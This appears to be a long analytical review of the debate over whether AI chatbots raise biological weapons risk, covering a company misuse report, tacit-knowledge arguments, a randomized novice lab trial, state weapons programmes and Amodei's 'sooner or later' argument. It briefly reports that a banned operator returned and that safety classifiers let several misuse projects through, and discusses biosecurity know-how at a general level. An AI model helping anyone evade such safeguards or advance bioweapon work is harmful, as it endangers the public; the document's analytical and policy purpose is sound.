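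Kevin Esvelt had overseen the two 2023 studies containing the claim that language models "will" spread dangerous abilities. In a comment that Wain-Hobson quotes, he said that none of the cases was evidence of an imminent attack. He was worried about the combination of AI that speeds up advanced biology, medicine supplies that depend on other countries, falling trust in public health agencies, and growing suspicion of vaccines. His worry is therefore conditional, and most of the conditions are social. Drew Endy, who had once called the spread of synthetic biology "uncontrollable", thought that today's chatbots had not transformed the threat, though models specialising in biology might. Marc Eloit, a retired virologist from the Institut Pasteur, had seen no example of work that scientists couldn't have done without AI, but thought AI was putting such methods within reach of more people.

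Eloit's two remarks are consistent only if uplift depends on who receives it. The five cases can't test the second remark, because everyone in them was already trained. Many security specialists nevertheless share his worry. *How AI makes biological research more dangerous* (Bettelheim and Owens, 2026) reports that the Institute for Security and Technology surveyed over 100 national security experts, and 70% agreed with the unspecific claim that AI meaningfully raises the risk of someone developing a biological weapon, or will within two to three years.

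### The commercial-interest objection

Companies may gain from warning that their products are dangerous, because a model that could help build a weapon sounds very capable. War on the Rocks reports that some people have dismissed insiders' warnings about AI as a hoax or a marketing stunt. After the misuse report appeared, The National (2026) quoted a social media user who complained that Anthropic makes claims "that cannot be verified" and that the media repeat them without question.

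The objection concerns the company's power as well as its vanity. Anthropic concluded from its cases that the safe way to offer advanced biological abilities is through programmes for trusted users, which it would run itself. It also said that AI companies can see threats that governments can't. Both points may be correct, but they make the company more important. An academic quoted by Wain-Hobson worried that a firm like Anthropic can now decide alone that a line of research is too dangerous and shut it down.

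In the companies' defence, a claim can serve their interests and still be true, as in the synthetic biology debate. The safeguards also cost them money and annoy customers, including biologists with good reasons for their questions. Much of the misuse report is unflattering to Anthropic, which admitted that a banned operator had returned within days and that its classifiers had let three of the five projects through.

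A company may exaggerate its model's capabilities to impress investors, but it has a reason to understate them when deciding whether the model has crossed a threshold, because crossing it brings restrictions. Suspicion of commercial motives should therefore apply to Anthropic's finding that Mythos 5 fell short of CB-2 at least as much as to its warnings.

The complaint about verification is the most damaging part of the objection. Anthropic withheld the names of the institutions because exposure could harm scientists who may have done nothing wrong. That is a decent reason, but Koblentz said he would need to know the institution, its funding and the researchers' publications to judge the cases. Reviewers could examine these details in confidence. Since April 2026, Anthropic has allowed the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company, to request outside review of its risk reports.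 Tom Inglesby, who directs the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, told Bettelheim and Owens that the public needs to know that somebody is reviewing the most powerful models for national security risks.

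## The dispute over whether AI can replace laboratory know-how

OpenAI's High threshold and Anthropic's CB-1 threshold both concern people with little training. Whether a model has reached either threshold depends on how much of a biologist's skill it can replace.

Two researchers at RAND argue that tacit knowledge was never as great an obstacle as people assumed. A scholar of weapons programmes replies that it is the main obstacle and that AI leaves it mostly in place. Laboratory scientists at SecureBio think the term "tacit knowledge" lumps together skills that take days to learn and skills that take years. Until 2026 there was little laboratory evidence to settle the dispute, because the few public studies of people doing hands-on work with AI were short or had ten participants or fewer.

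### The case for dropping the assumption

Brent and McKelvey (2025) argue in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk* that AI safety assessments may create a false sense of security. They had been blunter in a June 2025 preprint, *Contemporary AI foundation models increase biological weapons risk*, writing that assessments "mistakenly assume" that developing a biological weapon requires tacit knowledge.

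"Contemporary AI Foundation Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk" proposes breaking know-how into "elements of success", such as acquiring materials or performing a procedure, and asking whether a language model can put each one into words. If it can, the paper argues, there is little reason to believe that the work also depends on knowledge that can't be written down. The paper supports this with a case study of a lone bomb-maker, a review of past efforts to document how scientists construct pathogens, and a set of conversations with AI models.

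Brent and McKelvey assert that Anders Breivik, the Norwegian ultranationalist who made explosives for his 2011 attack, carried out operations easily more complex than the laboratory work that animal viruses require. *Tacit Knowledge and Biosecurity* (2026), a University of Virginia summary of the argument, describes how he taught himself from the internet without scientific training, obtained what he needed, and took the project from an idea to a working bomb.

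The case refutes the claim that nobody can do difficult technical work without formal training or a mentor. It is much weaker evidence of how often people without either succeed, because a man whose bomb worked gets far more attention than those who gave up.

Breivik also needed tacit knowledge. He stressed in his notes that written instructions were not enough, and that he had to choose between alternatives and deal with one unexpected problem after another. He acquired this know-how by practising alone, which undermines the idea that it must come from a teacher. He had no chatbot, so his success can't be evidence of uplift from AI.

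Breivik's success at chemistry also doesn't carry over neatly to biology, where a task with fewer steps can still be harder for a beginner. In *Tacit Knowledge*, an article for the Golden Gate Institute for AI, Olvera points out that a trace of contamination in chemistry usually stays small, while a single stray bacterium in biology multiplies and can overwhelm the intended culture within hours. Someone in an improvised laboratory might not understand for weeks why the work had failed. A reader with laboratory experience replied that Olvera was exaggerating, and that basic coordination and first-year knowledge are enough for most of the work. The two may be thinking of different steps. Either way, Breivik's case is good evidence that a determined person can learn alone, but it doesn't provide a success rate that applies to viruses.

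The conversations with AI are more direct evidence. Brent and McKelvey questioned three models from 2024 about recovering live poliovirus from synthetic DNA, and judged their guidance accurate. They concluded that models are "already capable of guiding motivated users to develop biological weapons". But, as with the MIT classroom exercise, accurate guidance doesn't show that a user could follow it successfully. Vogel's interviews about the same virus showed people failing with accurate instructions in front of them. A chatbot may help more than a printed protocol, since it can answer questions when something goes wrong. Testing this would require people to try the work in a laboratory, with a comparison group.

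### The anthrax plant at Stepnogorsk

In *Rethinking the De-skilling Narrative in AI and Biological Weapons Policy*, Ben Ouagrham-Gormley (2026) writes that since the 1980s people have claimed that one technology after another makes biological weapons easy to produce, and that AI is only the latest. Her main evidence against these claims comes from a Soviet factory.

Scientists at a Russian institute designed an anthrax weapon and sent detailed protocols and samples to a plant at Stepnogorsk in Kazakhstan, but the staff there could not produce it. Achieving production took five years, and the staff filled the gaps in their knowledge only when a team from the institute came to work alongside them. Adapting the process to the plant's equipment, staff and surroundings took three additional years of experiments, and the resulting weapon differed from the original design. Producers of the Soviet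 smallpox weapon had the same trouble when they took it over from its designers.

Ben Ouagrham-Gormley concludes that know-how lies in the way an organisation arranges its work as well as in individuals and teams. She also argues that a protocol reflects the conditions of the laboratory where it was written, so anyone who uses it elsewhere has to adapt it. Finally, she argues that each stage of turning a pathogen into a weapon needs different skills, and that a programme can fail because the stages don't fit together, even if its staff can manage each one separately.

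Her book *Barriers to Bioweapons* develops the same argument, and she described the research behind it in the Hear This Idea interview *Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley on Barriers to Bioweapons*. She and a colleague had interviewed former American and Soviet weapons scientists. The leading virologists recruited to one new Soviet facility needed about five years to learn the work, even with experienced weapons scientists training them. The Americans, who started from nothing, told her they needed about two decades to feel they knew enough. Skill with one pathogen also helped little with the next, so a programme that switched pathogens after a failure largely had to start again.

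She often heard a different answer at first. When she asked a former Soviet scientist whether terrorists could make an anthrax weapon, he thought it would be easy. She then had him go through the process stage by stage, and he kept adding things the terrorists would need to know until he decided it was not so simple. American veterans reacted the same way. This is a reason to be wary of quick answers from experts, including their answers to surveys. But listing obstacles for an interviewer will probably make a task seem harder to people, regardless of how hard it actually is.

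The five years at Stepnogorsk set neither a minimum nor a maximum for anyone else. The argument from Stepnogorsk is that if a superpower struggled even with the instructions, samples and trained staff, amateurs would do worse. This is persuasive about skill in general, but Stepnogorsk was a factory that had to take over a process from another laboratory and produce a weapon in quantity for a possible war. A small group with smaller aims would not face all of these difficulties. But it would have no visiting experts to help, and Ben Ouagrham-Gormley adds that covert programmes tend to organise themselves to avoid detection, which hinders learning.

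Aum Shinrikyo, whose attempts to make biological weapons failed, is a closer comparison. Olvera reports that the cult had an estimated $1 billion and a team that included doctors, engineers and microbiologists. The reader who thought she exaggerated about laboratory skill called Aum's incompetence freakish and doubted it would happen again. Aum's failure and the Norwegian's success are single cases with about equal weight as evidence, and neither can establish how often groups like these would succeed.

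Ben Ouagrham-Gormley makes two arguments about AI itself. The first is that novices can't tell when a chatbot's advice is wrong, which matters less as models make fewer mistakes. The second is that even flawless instructions don't give anyone laboratory skill or the expertise to adjust for local conditions. This argument still holds as models improve, but it doesn't rule out people gaining skill by practising with good instructions, as Breivik did.

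Part of the dispute is about definitions. Brent and McKelvey treat knowledge as no longer tacit once somebody has put it into words, so anything a model can explain isn't tacit, and what remains may or may not be important. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley objects that analysts make the problem look solvable by defining tacit knowledge as a collection of tips. OpenAI's o3 model outperformed 94% of expert virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, which is meant to probe hands-on knowledge. Jasper Götting, a researcher at SecureBio, suggested to Transformer that people call such knowledge tacit because they can't hold so many scattered facts in their heads without years of experience to connect them. If he is right, that partly supports Brent and McKelvey, because some of what was considered craft is memory that a chatbot can supply, though it still can't supply manual skill or an experienced team.

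### Skills ranked by how long they take to learn

*The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* (Jia, Chandler Bostock, Mak and four SecureBio colleagues, 2026) estimates how long each skill takes to acquire, which avoids the argument over definitions. The estimates draw on about 60 years of combined laboratory experience.

| Skill | Estimated time to learn |
|---|---|
| Manual techniques, such as measuring small amounts of liquid | Days with supervision, weeks without |
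| Carrying out a procedure in order and on time | Weeks to months |
| Recognising common failures | Weeks to months |
| Adjusting a procedure to local conditions | Months to years |
| Diagnosing failures that the documentation doesn't cover | Years |

Jia and colleagues accept that the expert judgement listed at the bottom of the table is a real barrier to novices. But they claim that the simplest path to misuse "only requires foundational lab skills", so novices' inexperience is poor protection against misuse.

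Jia and colleagues cite the 131,500 biology degrees awarded in the United States in 2022 and the 7,500 students who enter the iGEM competition each year as evidence that such skills are common. Jefferson and colleagues had used the same competition to show how often students' experiments fail. The number of entrants can't settle the disagreement because it doesn't show how many projects worked. Most of these students also had teachers, so the figures show that many people can learn basic laboratory work with training, but not that an attacker working alone could learn it, as Jia and colleagues' argument requires.

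Their claim also assumes that nothing unfamiliar goes wrong. Olvera, in *AI Can Help Plan a Bioweapon. Building One is Still Hard*, multiplies the chances of seven steps, as in the product model of risk. With a 50% chance of success at each step, she gets under 1%, and she infers that help with some of the steps would leave the odds extremely low. That follows if people get only one attempt at each step. But if they can tell when a step has failed and try it up to three times, with the same chance each time, each step succeeds 87.5% of the time and the whole project 39% of the time. Extra attempts help little if people can't tell that a step has failed or repeat the same mistake every time.

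Recognising and correcting failures may matter more than being able to perform the steps. Jia and colleagues themselves estimate that learning to handle common failures takes weeks or months, and that undocumented ones take years. A novice who learns the basics quickly may still be unable to fix an undocumented failure. Jia and colleagues also count adjusting to local conditions, which took up three years at Stepnogorsk, among the skills that are slow to learn. They agree with Ben Ouagrham-Gormley about which skills are hard, but disagree about whether a dangerous project would need those skills.

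Jia and colleagues left the effect of AI to a later article, so their estimates describe how people learn without it. AI might shorten the slow stages, but the evidence so far is mixed. In *LabBench*, Reilly, Damon and McKinnon (2026) gave leading AI agents the records from 20 real decisions in drug discovery and genomics and asked what the laboratory should do next. The agents interpreted earlier experiments well but rarely chose the right one to run next. The two best, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, met about 41% of the criteria.

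Those scores are rough, because there were only 20 tasks and one attempt at each. The criteria also reflect what the laboratory decided, and another choice might sometimes have been as good. The agents needed only one-sentence hints to show that they had the relevant knowledge, which is more revealing than the scores. Experts can give such hints but novices usually can't, which suggests that these systems will help experts first. Most of the biosecurity experts Transformer interviewed were likewise more worried about sophisticated actors than about novices. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science*, published in November 2026, introduces a larger test of AI agents, with 100 routine tasks.

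### The trial with 153 novices

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the laboratory trial whose outcome Parry and colleagues had asked forecasters to predict. The researchers worked with Active Site, a non-profit in Massachusetts, and recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates. They randomly assigned 77 to use the internet and chatbots from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and the other 76 to use the internet alone. The companies' filters for dangerous content were off.

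The participants worked on their own in an equipped laboratory, in 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. They had five tasks that together imitated making a virus from its genetic sequence, using a harmless virus. The organisers told them what to achieve but not how, and they had to choose their materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. The staff who assessed the samples did not know which group had produced them.

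People from both sides of the wider argument took part in the study. Kathleen Vogel sat on its advisory board, and Luca Righetti, who built the GovAI risk model, was a senior author. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body set up by AI companies, partly funded the study, but funders had no authority over its design.

The main measure, chosen in advance, was how many participants completed the three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Four of the 77 participants with chatbots did so (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%).

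The trial did not detect a benefit from chatbots, but this null result does not rule one out. The success rate with chatbots was 0.79 times the rate without them, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. If 6.6% of novices succeed without AI, that range corresponds to roughly 2% to 17% succeeding with it. The result is therefore consistent with chatbots considerably reducing a novice's chances of success or more than doubling them.

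The interval is wide because so few people finished. Two more successes in the chatbot group would have put it ahead. Hong and colleagues had planned for completion rates of 18.8% without chatbots and 40.4% with them, for which 153 people would have been enough. They calculated that at the rates they actually saw, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

The comparison between the groups remains uncertain, but the trial shows much more clearly that chatbots of that generation could not get most novices through the work. Of the 77 people who had chatbots, 73 failed, and a 95% interval calculated from the published counts puts the success rate between 2% and 13%. Predictions that the chatbots of 2025 would turn beginners into competent virologists within eight weeks were wrong.

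Hong and colleagues combined the results of all five tasks in a single statistical model. They estimated that chatbots made success at a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62, and that the probability of any benefit was 85.5%. This is a reasonable best guess, and it fits a modest benefit better than none. But they chose this analysis after low completion rates had weakened the planned one, and the interval includes no effect. The estimate also covers only laboratory tasks, so it doesn't mean that chatbots increase the risk of an attack 1.4-fold.

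The chatbot group also had more people succeed than the other group at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that Hong and colleagues tracked. The clearest difference was in growing cells, where 68.8% of the chatbot group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the other group, and did so about six days sooner.

More than half of the novices (55.3%) managed the cell-culture task with search engines and videos. Hong and colleagues had expected it to be hard, because people traditionally learn sterile technique and the look of healthy cells from someone experienced. The result is evidence against the view that laboratory skill needs a mentor, and it supports Jia and colleagues' view that people can pick up basic skills in weeks. However, measuring liquids, the most basic task, went so badly at first that the organisers relaxed the entry requirement on the second day, and very few people completed every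 task.

Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single chatbot, presumably because videos can show movements that text can only describe. Over the eight weeks, participants with chatbots came to see them as less useful, while those without became more confident that chatbots would have helped.

### Bad hands or bad advice

Completion rates may have been low because the novices were clumsy or because the chatbots gave them wrong answers. Joe Torres, one of the trial's senior authors, blamed the chatbots at least in part. Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism* quotes him saying that the models would often "rapidly produce answers that looked plausible but were wrong".

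In *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) and colleagues at SecureBio and RAND re-examined the participants' conversations and notebooks. They looked at the DNA assembly task, where participants had to choose the right materials and method on a computer before doing anything by hand. The original analysis counted 56 people in the chatbot group as having chosen correctly, but only 12 of them went on to succeed, which looked like a failure of manual skill.

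But many of the 56 had requested several materials, only some of which were correct. When Rodriguez and colleagues checked what people had used in their last attempt, only 29 had both the right materials and the right method. Twelve successes out of 29 is 41%, about twice the rate the original count implied.

This is good evidence that missing manual skill was not the whole explanation. It is weaker evidence that good advice would have solved the problem, because those who chose correctly may also have been more capable, and most of them still failed. If the other 31 people who requested materials had been just as capable, correct advice would have raised the number of successes from 12 to about 25 out of 77. That would be a large improvement on one task, but most participants would still have failed it.

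Rodriguez and colleagues add that models from 2026 no longer make several of these mistakes and cope much better with badly worded questions. They infer that a new trial could find greater uplift, which is plausible and is the main reason not to treat the earlier trial as conclusive about current AI. Hong and colleagues also warned against using their results to estimate the worst that leading models could do. Still, their trial suggests that improvements in a model's answers may not fully carry over to its user's work in the laboratory.

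In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), a Scale Labs study of computer-based tasks, access to AI raised novices' accuracy from about 5% to over 17%, and assisted novices outperformed experts on several tests. The study reports the gain in accuracy as 4.16 times, but that figure is an odds ratio, and accuracy itself rose a little over threefold. The assisted novices scored 28% on the Virology Capabilities Test. According to Hindustan Times, the latest models scored between 55% and 61% on their own. Some of the difference may come from comparing different models, but novices evidently don't get all the help a chatbot can give. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, compares the two studies and suggests that uplift may be substantially greater for digital analysis than for physical laboratory work.

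Some AI developers have begun to run their own trials. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026) describes one that compared how well its Beam model and a rival's, Kimi K3, helped novices write a plan. Unlike OpenAI's comparison with 2021, this trial tested what one more model would add. But it was too small for a statistically significant result and involved no laboratory work, so it can't show whether the plans would have succeeded. Reflection wrote that its laboratory trials for more capable models were at an early stage.

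### The four questions applied

Each source's main claim is about a barrier, so none needs an estimate of how many people want to attack. The table assesses each claim on the four questions.

| Source | Treats the spread of AI as unstoppable? | Equates a test score with what people can do? | Ignores motive or derives it from capability? | Leaves out defences and institutions? | Kind of claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
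| Brent and McKelvey | No | Yes | No | No | Conditional |
| Ben Ouagrham-Gormley | No | No | No | No | Conditional |
| Jia and colleagues | No | Partly | No | No | Conditional |
| Hong and colleagues | No | No | No | No | Conditional |

Brent and McKelvey come closest to determinism. Their title states, without specifics, that AI models increase the risk, and they wrote in the June preprint that the time for useful new tests "may have already closed". But their main claim is conditional, because it concerns "motivated users", and they recommend better tests and broader interventions. They also attribute part of the danger to complacent safety assessments, which people can correct. The weak step in their argument is inferring a user's success from a model's accurate answers.

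Ben Ouagrham-Gormley treats technology as one factor among many, and recommends export controls and inspections because they disrupt a programme's learning. She also writes that every form of tacit knowledge is necessary to repeat past work, but her evidence comes from a few difficult state programmes and can't establish this for every possible project.

Jia and colleagues discuss people who already want to cause harm. They argue that these people's inexperience is a weak defence, which is a reason to have other defences too. Their rating is "partly" because they cite no AI test scores but do treat the number of people trained in biology as a guide to what untrained people could do.

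Hong and colleagues measured what people did and limited their conclusion to novices, laboratory tasks and the models available in mid-2025. Readers who cite the trial as proof that AI can't help novices ignore these limits.

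## Whether new technology makes states want biological weapons

The dispute over laboratory know-how concerns what people could do if they wanted a biological weapon. Many governments already employ skilled biologists and still have no weapons programme, so for them intent matters more. Some researchers worry that better technology will make the weapons more tempting. Glenn Cross and Seth Carus, who have both written histories of state programmes, call that worry technological determinism.

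Cross and Carus (2025), in *Is a biological weapons arms race on the horizon?*, define determinism as the belief that technology drives adoption "independent of political, economic, bureaucratic, or societal inputs". They add Vogel's point that determinists often assume a "technological imperative", the idea that developments cannot be stopped once they have begun. They apply the label to experts who argue that combined advances in biotechnology, AI, robotics and other fields can give states and non-state groups an incentive to develop biological weapons. Their two examples are *Bio Plus X* (Brockmann, Bauer and Boulanin, 2019), a report from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, and *Guarding Against Catastrophic Biological Risks* (Yassif, Korol and Kane, 2023), an article from the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a non-profit organisation.

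Cross and Carus's definition describes hard determinism, in which technology brings about change by itself. But the assumption they attribute to their opponents is much milder, that new technology will make biological weapons more attractive by making them easier to acquire and more effective. A state could find the weapons more attractive than before and still decide against them. Later, Cross and Carus reject a far stronger claim, that scientific advances "will inevitably motivate interest" in the weapons. Whether their accusation of determinism is fair depends on which of these claims the two publications make.

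### What the accused authors wrote

Brockmann and colleagues examined how 3D printing, AI and robotics might combine with biology. They wrote that each "could facilitate" the development or production of biological weapons, but that the impact "should not be exaggerated", because using these technologies for that purpose still takes considerable expertise. They also cite Vogel on tacit knowledge.

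They also thought an attacker might ignore a new technology, because only a motivated actor with ample resources would be likely to try to develop a biological weapon aimed at particular people, and most attackers with that goal would use a gun or poison instead. Cross and Carus themselves list the value of alternative weapons among the things a state has to weigh.

Some sentences in the report are less guarded. Brockmann and colleagues wrote that digital data and more accessible synthetic biology had "already drastically reduced the barrier of entry" to developing biological weapons, which is hard to reconcile with their own warning against exaggeration. They also wrote that the convergence of these technologies with biology "is bound to have an impact" on the risks. They did not claim in either sentence that states would therefore want the weapons. Their chapter on the technologies describes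 what the tools would let someone do, so it is an odd example of an argument about incentives.

Yassif and colleagues list several reasons a state might want biological weapons: suspicion of its rivals, the appeal of an attack it could deny, the hope of a cheaper deterrent than nuclear weapons, and bureaucratic pressure inside large government organisations. They then write that advances in technology "could influence all of these considerations" and shape how states weigh costs against benefits. They treat technology as one influence on a political decision, which is not determinism by Cross and Carus's definition.

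Their proposals confirm this reading, because all of them would work by changing what leaders expect to gain or lose. They want more openness about biological research, better ways of tracing an outbreak to its source, and consequences for states that violate the Biological Weapons Convention. Cross and Carus also cite an NTI collection of essays on making biological weapons unattractive to states.

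Yassif and colleagues come closest to determinism when they write that it may be impossible to limit what well-resourced states can do in biology. But they give this as a reason to work on states' intentions instead.

Both sides cite *COVID, Choices and a Darker Biological Weapons Future?* (2020), a short article that James Revill and John Borrie wrote for UNIDIR, the United Nations' disarmament research institute. Cross and Carus cite it for its warning against "the trap of technological determinism". But Revill and Borrie also wrote that advances in the life sciences might make Cold War weapons more effective, and that incentives and disincentives shape what states choose. Yassif and colleagues make almost the same argument, so it is hard to see how their article can be determinist if Revill and Borrie's is a warning against determinism.

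Cross and Carus could have found blunter statements elsewhere. *Deterrence in the Age of Weaponizable Biotechnology* describes recent developments as "overcoming many of the challenges that previously made biological weapons impractical". Even this claim is about how practical the weapons are and leaves open who would build them.

### Why states have built them

Cross and Carus argue that whether states want biological weapons depends most on utility, meaning what leaders think the weapons could do for them. They judge that this utility has been low, because states have almost never used the weapons in war. The only large-scale use they count is Japan's, against China during the Second World War.

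The fact that a weapon has not been used does not prove that it is useless. No country has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945, yet several still prize theirs. Cross and Carus have a good answer: a deterrent works only if the enemy knows about it, but states keep their biological programmes secret. They also point out that France, Britain and the United States abandoned biological weapons and relied on nuclear ones for deterrence.

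They think bureaucracy influences whether states want biological weapons more than people often realise. In several countries, influential scientists persuaded the government to start a programme with only a vague idea of how the weapons would be useful, and some programmes then had to look for a military purpose. Perceived threats matter too. The Allies organised their wartime programmes so they could retaliate if Germany used biological weapons, and Rhodesia and South Africa used biological agents against guerrillas.

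Other scholars give more weight to norms, the widely shared view that such weapons are unacceptable. *High-risk human-caused pathogen exposure events from 1975-2016* calls norms a "key purported factor" in large states' trend away from these weapons after the Biological Weapons Convention. Cross and Carus argue instead that states readily renounce weapons they consider nearly useless. The dates partly support them, since Western programmes had ended by the end of the 1960s, before the treaty opened for signature in 1972, and the number of programmes worldwide peaked after it came into force in 1975. But Cross and Carus acknowledge that states' eagerness to hide their programmes suggests that norms have some influence.

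Cross and Carus's emphasis on utility makes the charge of determinism harder to sustain. If states have avoided biological weapons mainly because the weapons weren't much use, a technology that made them more useful would weaken that reason. They answer that recent advances do not seem to have changed the weapons' utility significantly. They may be right, but that is a judgement about what the technology can do, and disagreeing with it doesn't make someone a determinist.

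Four months earlier, Cross had written about the technology in stronger terms. In *Will China Force a Rethink of Biological Warfare?*, Mauroni and Cross (2025) wrote that revolutionary capabilities in biology "have transformed the threat". They were discussing what form an attack might take, so Cross can consistently believe that few states want to carry one out. Still, the statement is in tension with his and Carus's view that arguments about science having "changed the equation" are unconvincing.

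### What the historical record can show

Cross and Carus's main evidence is their finding that only about two dozen countries have had organised biological weapons programmes since the beginning of the twentieth century. Seven countries pursued them between the world wars, and the number active at once peaked at ten in the late 1970s. In April 2025 the US government said that Russia and North Korea had programmes, and expressed concerns about Iran and China. Even if all four have one, that is well below the peak.

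Most programmes were also small. They typically had fewer than 100 staff and never possessed an effective weapon. The main exception was the Soviet programme, which employed tens of thousands of people and lasted more than six decades.

Biotechnology has spread widely since the 1970s, but the number of known biological weapons programmes has not risen with it. Cross and Carus call it the "obvious conclusion" that capabilities "are not being translated into intent".

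This conclusion is less obvious than they suggest, because the count leaves out undiscovered programmes. Cross and Carus themselves describe how badly intelligence agencies have assessed other countries' programmes. During the Second World War, the Allies overestimated Germany's programme and seem to have had no idea of the extent of Japan's. Near the end of the Cold War, American intelligence grossly underestimated the Soviet programme, which a former director of the US National Intelligence Council described as its most significant failure of the period. Cross and Carus consider today's methods largely incapable of detecting covert programmes, especially small ones.

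A flat count of known programmes is weak evidence against a small rise in the number of programmes, but much stronger evidence against a large one. Suppose, for illustration, that agencies have a one-in-four chance of discovering any given small programme, and that each discovery is independent of the others. The chance that they would miss every new programme would be about 32% if four states had secretly started one, but only 0.3% if twenty had.

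Secrecy also makes it harder to explain states' motives. Cross and Carus write that in most cases outsiders do not know precisely why a state started its programme. That is a reason to doubt claims that technology was the cause, but it should also make Cross and Carus less confident that low utility explains why other states held back.

Cross and Carus's evidence about arms races has a similar weakness. They find little sign that states start programmes mainly to match a rival's, and note that Russia's accusations of secret American biological weapons work have not prompted any country to develop its own. But by their own account, most of the world outside Russia and its allies seems to have rejected those accusations, so the episode shows little about how a government would react to a threat it believed in. The Allied programmes of the Second World War are better evidence, and Cross and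 Carus say fear of German weapons helped motivate them.

### Three claims about capability and motive

Cross and Carus also grant that capabilities, including potential ones, "can shape intent". In the history they recount, the scientists who lobbied for weapons programmes did so because they saw that biological agents could, in theory, become weapons. This possibility helped to create a motive, but only because particular people believed in it and had influence over their governments.

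After this concession, Cross and Carus have little ground for objecting when Yassif and colleagues write that technology "could" affect a state's calculations. They can still disagree about how large the effect is, and about whether recent advances have been important enough to produce it. The answer may differ for three claims that both sides tend to run together:

- **Capability creates motive.** A state with no interest in biological weapons starts to want them because it could make them.
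- **Capability lets an existing motive succeed.** A state that already wants the weapons becomes able to make ones that work.
- **Capability changes the cost of a choice.** A state comparing the weapons with its other options finds them cheaper or more useful than before.

The number of known programmes is mainly evidence about whether being able to make biological weapons leads states to want them. Yassif and colleagues write that many states have the latent capability to run a programme. If that were enough to make states want one, there should be far more programmes than anyone has found, and intelligence agencies must have missed nearly all of them. Cross and Carus therefore have good evidence that capability alone rarely makes states want biological weapons, but the writers they criticise had not claimed that it does.

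The count barely helps in judging whether better technology lets states that already want biological weapons make effective ones, because it includes every programme whether or not its weapons worked. *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity* describes how state programmes, including the Soviet one, used the latest science to design agents not previously seen in nature. The Soviet Union already had a programme, so its progress increased the danger without adding to the count. If most past programmes never had an effective weapon, better technology could considerably help any state that tried again.

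It is harder to tell whether capability has changed the strength of states' reasons for not seeking biological weapons, because one of those reasons can weaken with no visible effect until something else changes. Suppose a government scores the benefit of a biological weapon at 20 points, the technical difficulty at 20 and the political risk at 30. The drawbacks total 50, so it doesn't start a programme. New technology halves the technical difficulty, but the drawbacks still total 40, so the government still doesn't start one. Then a war raises the benefit to 45, and the government goes ahead. With the old technology, the drawbacks would have outweighed the benefit even during the war. Anyone counting programmes before the war would have wrongly concluded that the technology made no difference.

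*Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity* argues that the logic of deterrence could give states an incentive to develop exceptionally destructive biological weapons if politics became more unstable or the Biological Weapons Convention broke down. Because this claim is conditional, the absence of such weapons in calmer times doesn't refute it.

Political considerations can also make states either more or less interested in biological weapons. Yassif and colleagues think the damage done by COVID-19 may have made these weapons more attractive, while Cross and Carus think its uncontrollable spread probably put states off releasing anything contagious. According to *Biosafety and biosecurity challenges during the COVID-19 pandemic and beyond*, the Council on Strategic Risks, a think tank, had already imagined both outcomes. Both effects may be real, and may differ between governments.

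### Why small groups are a separate case

Cross and Carus criticize arguments about "state and non-state actors", but most of their evidence is about states. The low military utility of biological weapons gives a general good reason to prefer missiles, but it matters much less to a group that has no missiles and isn't trying to win a war. Such a group may also care little about sanctions or its reputation, which help to restrain governments.

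Many states could assemble the scientists and money for a biological weapons programme, so those without one most likely lack it because their leaders don't want it. But a small group that has made no attack may have lacked either the wish or the ability. Cross and Carus nevertheless treat the absence of any known biological attack since the 2001 anthrax letters as a sign that non-state groups, too, have little interest.

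Yassif and colleagues therefore recommend influencing the intentions of states, but restricting non-state groups' access to materials, equipment and expertise. They argue that some apocalyptic groups would readily cause a global catastrophe if they could, and quote Lawrence Kerr, a former US health official, who said that there were once 3,000 named apocalyptic groups worldwide. That figure is a poor guide to the number of potential attackers, because many people who expect the world to end do not want to cause it.

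Cross and Carus agree that apocalyptic groups are the only non-state actors likely to want a pandemic, but report that "exhaustive efforts" to identify any today have failed. They cite no source for those efforts. Even a thorough search could miss a group that had not yet attracted attention, or a person acting alone.

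## The argument that someone will do it sooner or later

Finding no apocalyptic group today would be less reassuring if millions of people gained the means to cause a pandemic and kept them for decades. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, bases a warning on this possibility in *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026). His argument doesn't depend on identifying a likely attacker. He worries that many people may want to kill on a huge scale, and that if AI gives them an easy way to do so, "sooner or later one of them will do it".

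### Amodei's premises

The argument has four premises and a conclusion:

1. Killing millions of people takes both motive and ability.
2. Few people have had both, partly because those with the ability usually have a good career and a lot to lose.
3. AI will provide the ability without the training.
4. Many people will have access to such AI, and some of them will want to kill.
5. Sooner or later, one of them will.

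Mass killing takes both motive and ability. Amodei explains why the two rarely coincide by describing the person who could release a plague today, probably a molecular biologist with a doctorate, a stable personality and good prospects. He names some exceptions, including Bruce Ivins, the mathematician Theodore Kaczynski, who evaded the FBI for nearly 20 years, and Aum Shinrikyo, which killed 14 people with nerve gas in the Tokyo subway. None of them used a contagious agent, and Amodei thinks this is because they weren't able to. Aum's failures with biological weapons support this explanation, but Kaczynski and Ivins may not have wanted an epidemic.

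An example with invented numbers shows why it matters who has the ability. Suppose one person in a million wants to cause mass death and one in 100,000 has the ability to. If the two were unrelated, a world of 8 billion people would contain, on average, 0.08 people with both the motive and the ability. If AI raised the share with the ability to one in 1,000, there would be eight. Amodei suspects that people with the ability are less likely than average to have the motive. If so, the starting figure would be below 0.08 and the increase would be steeper.

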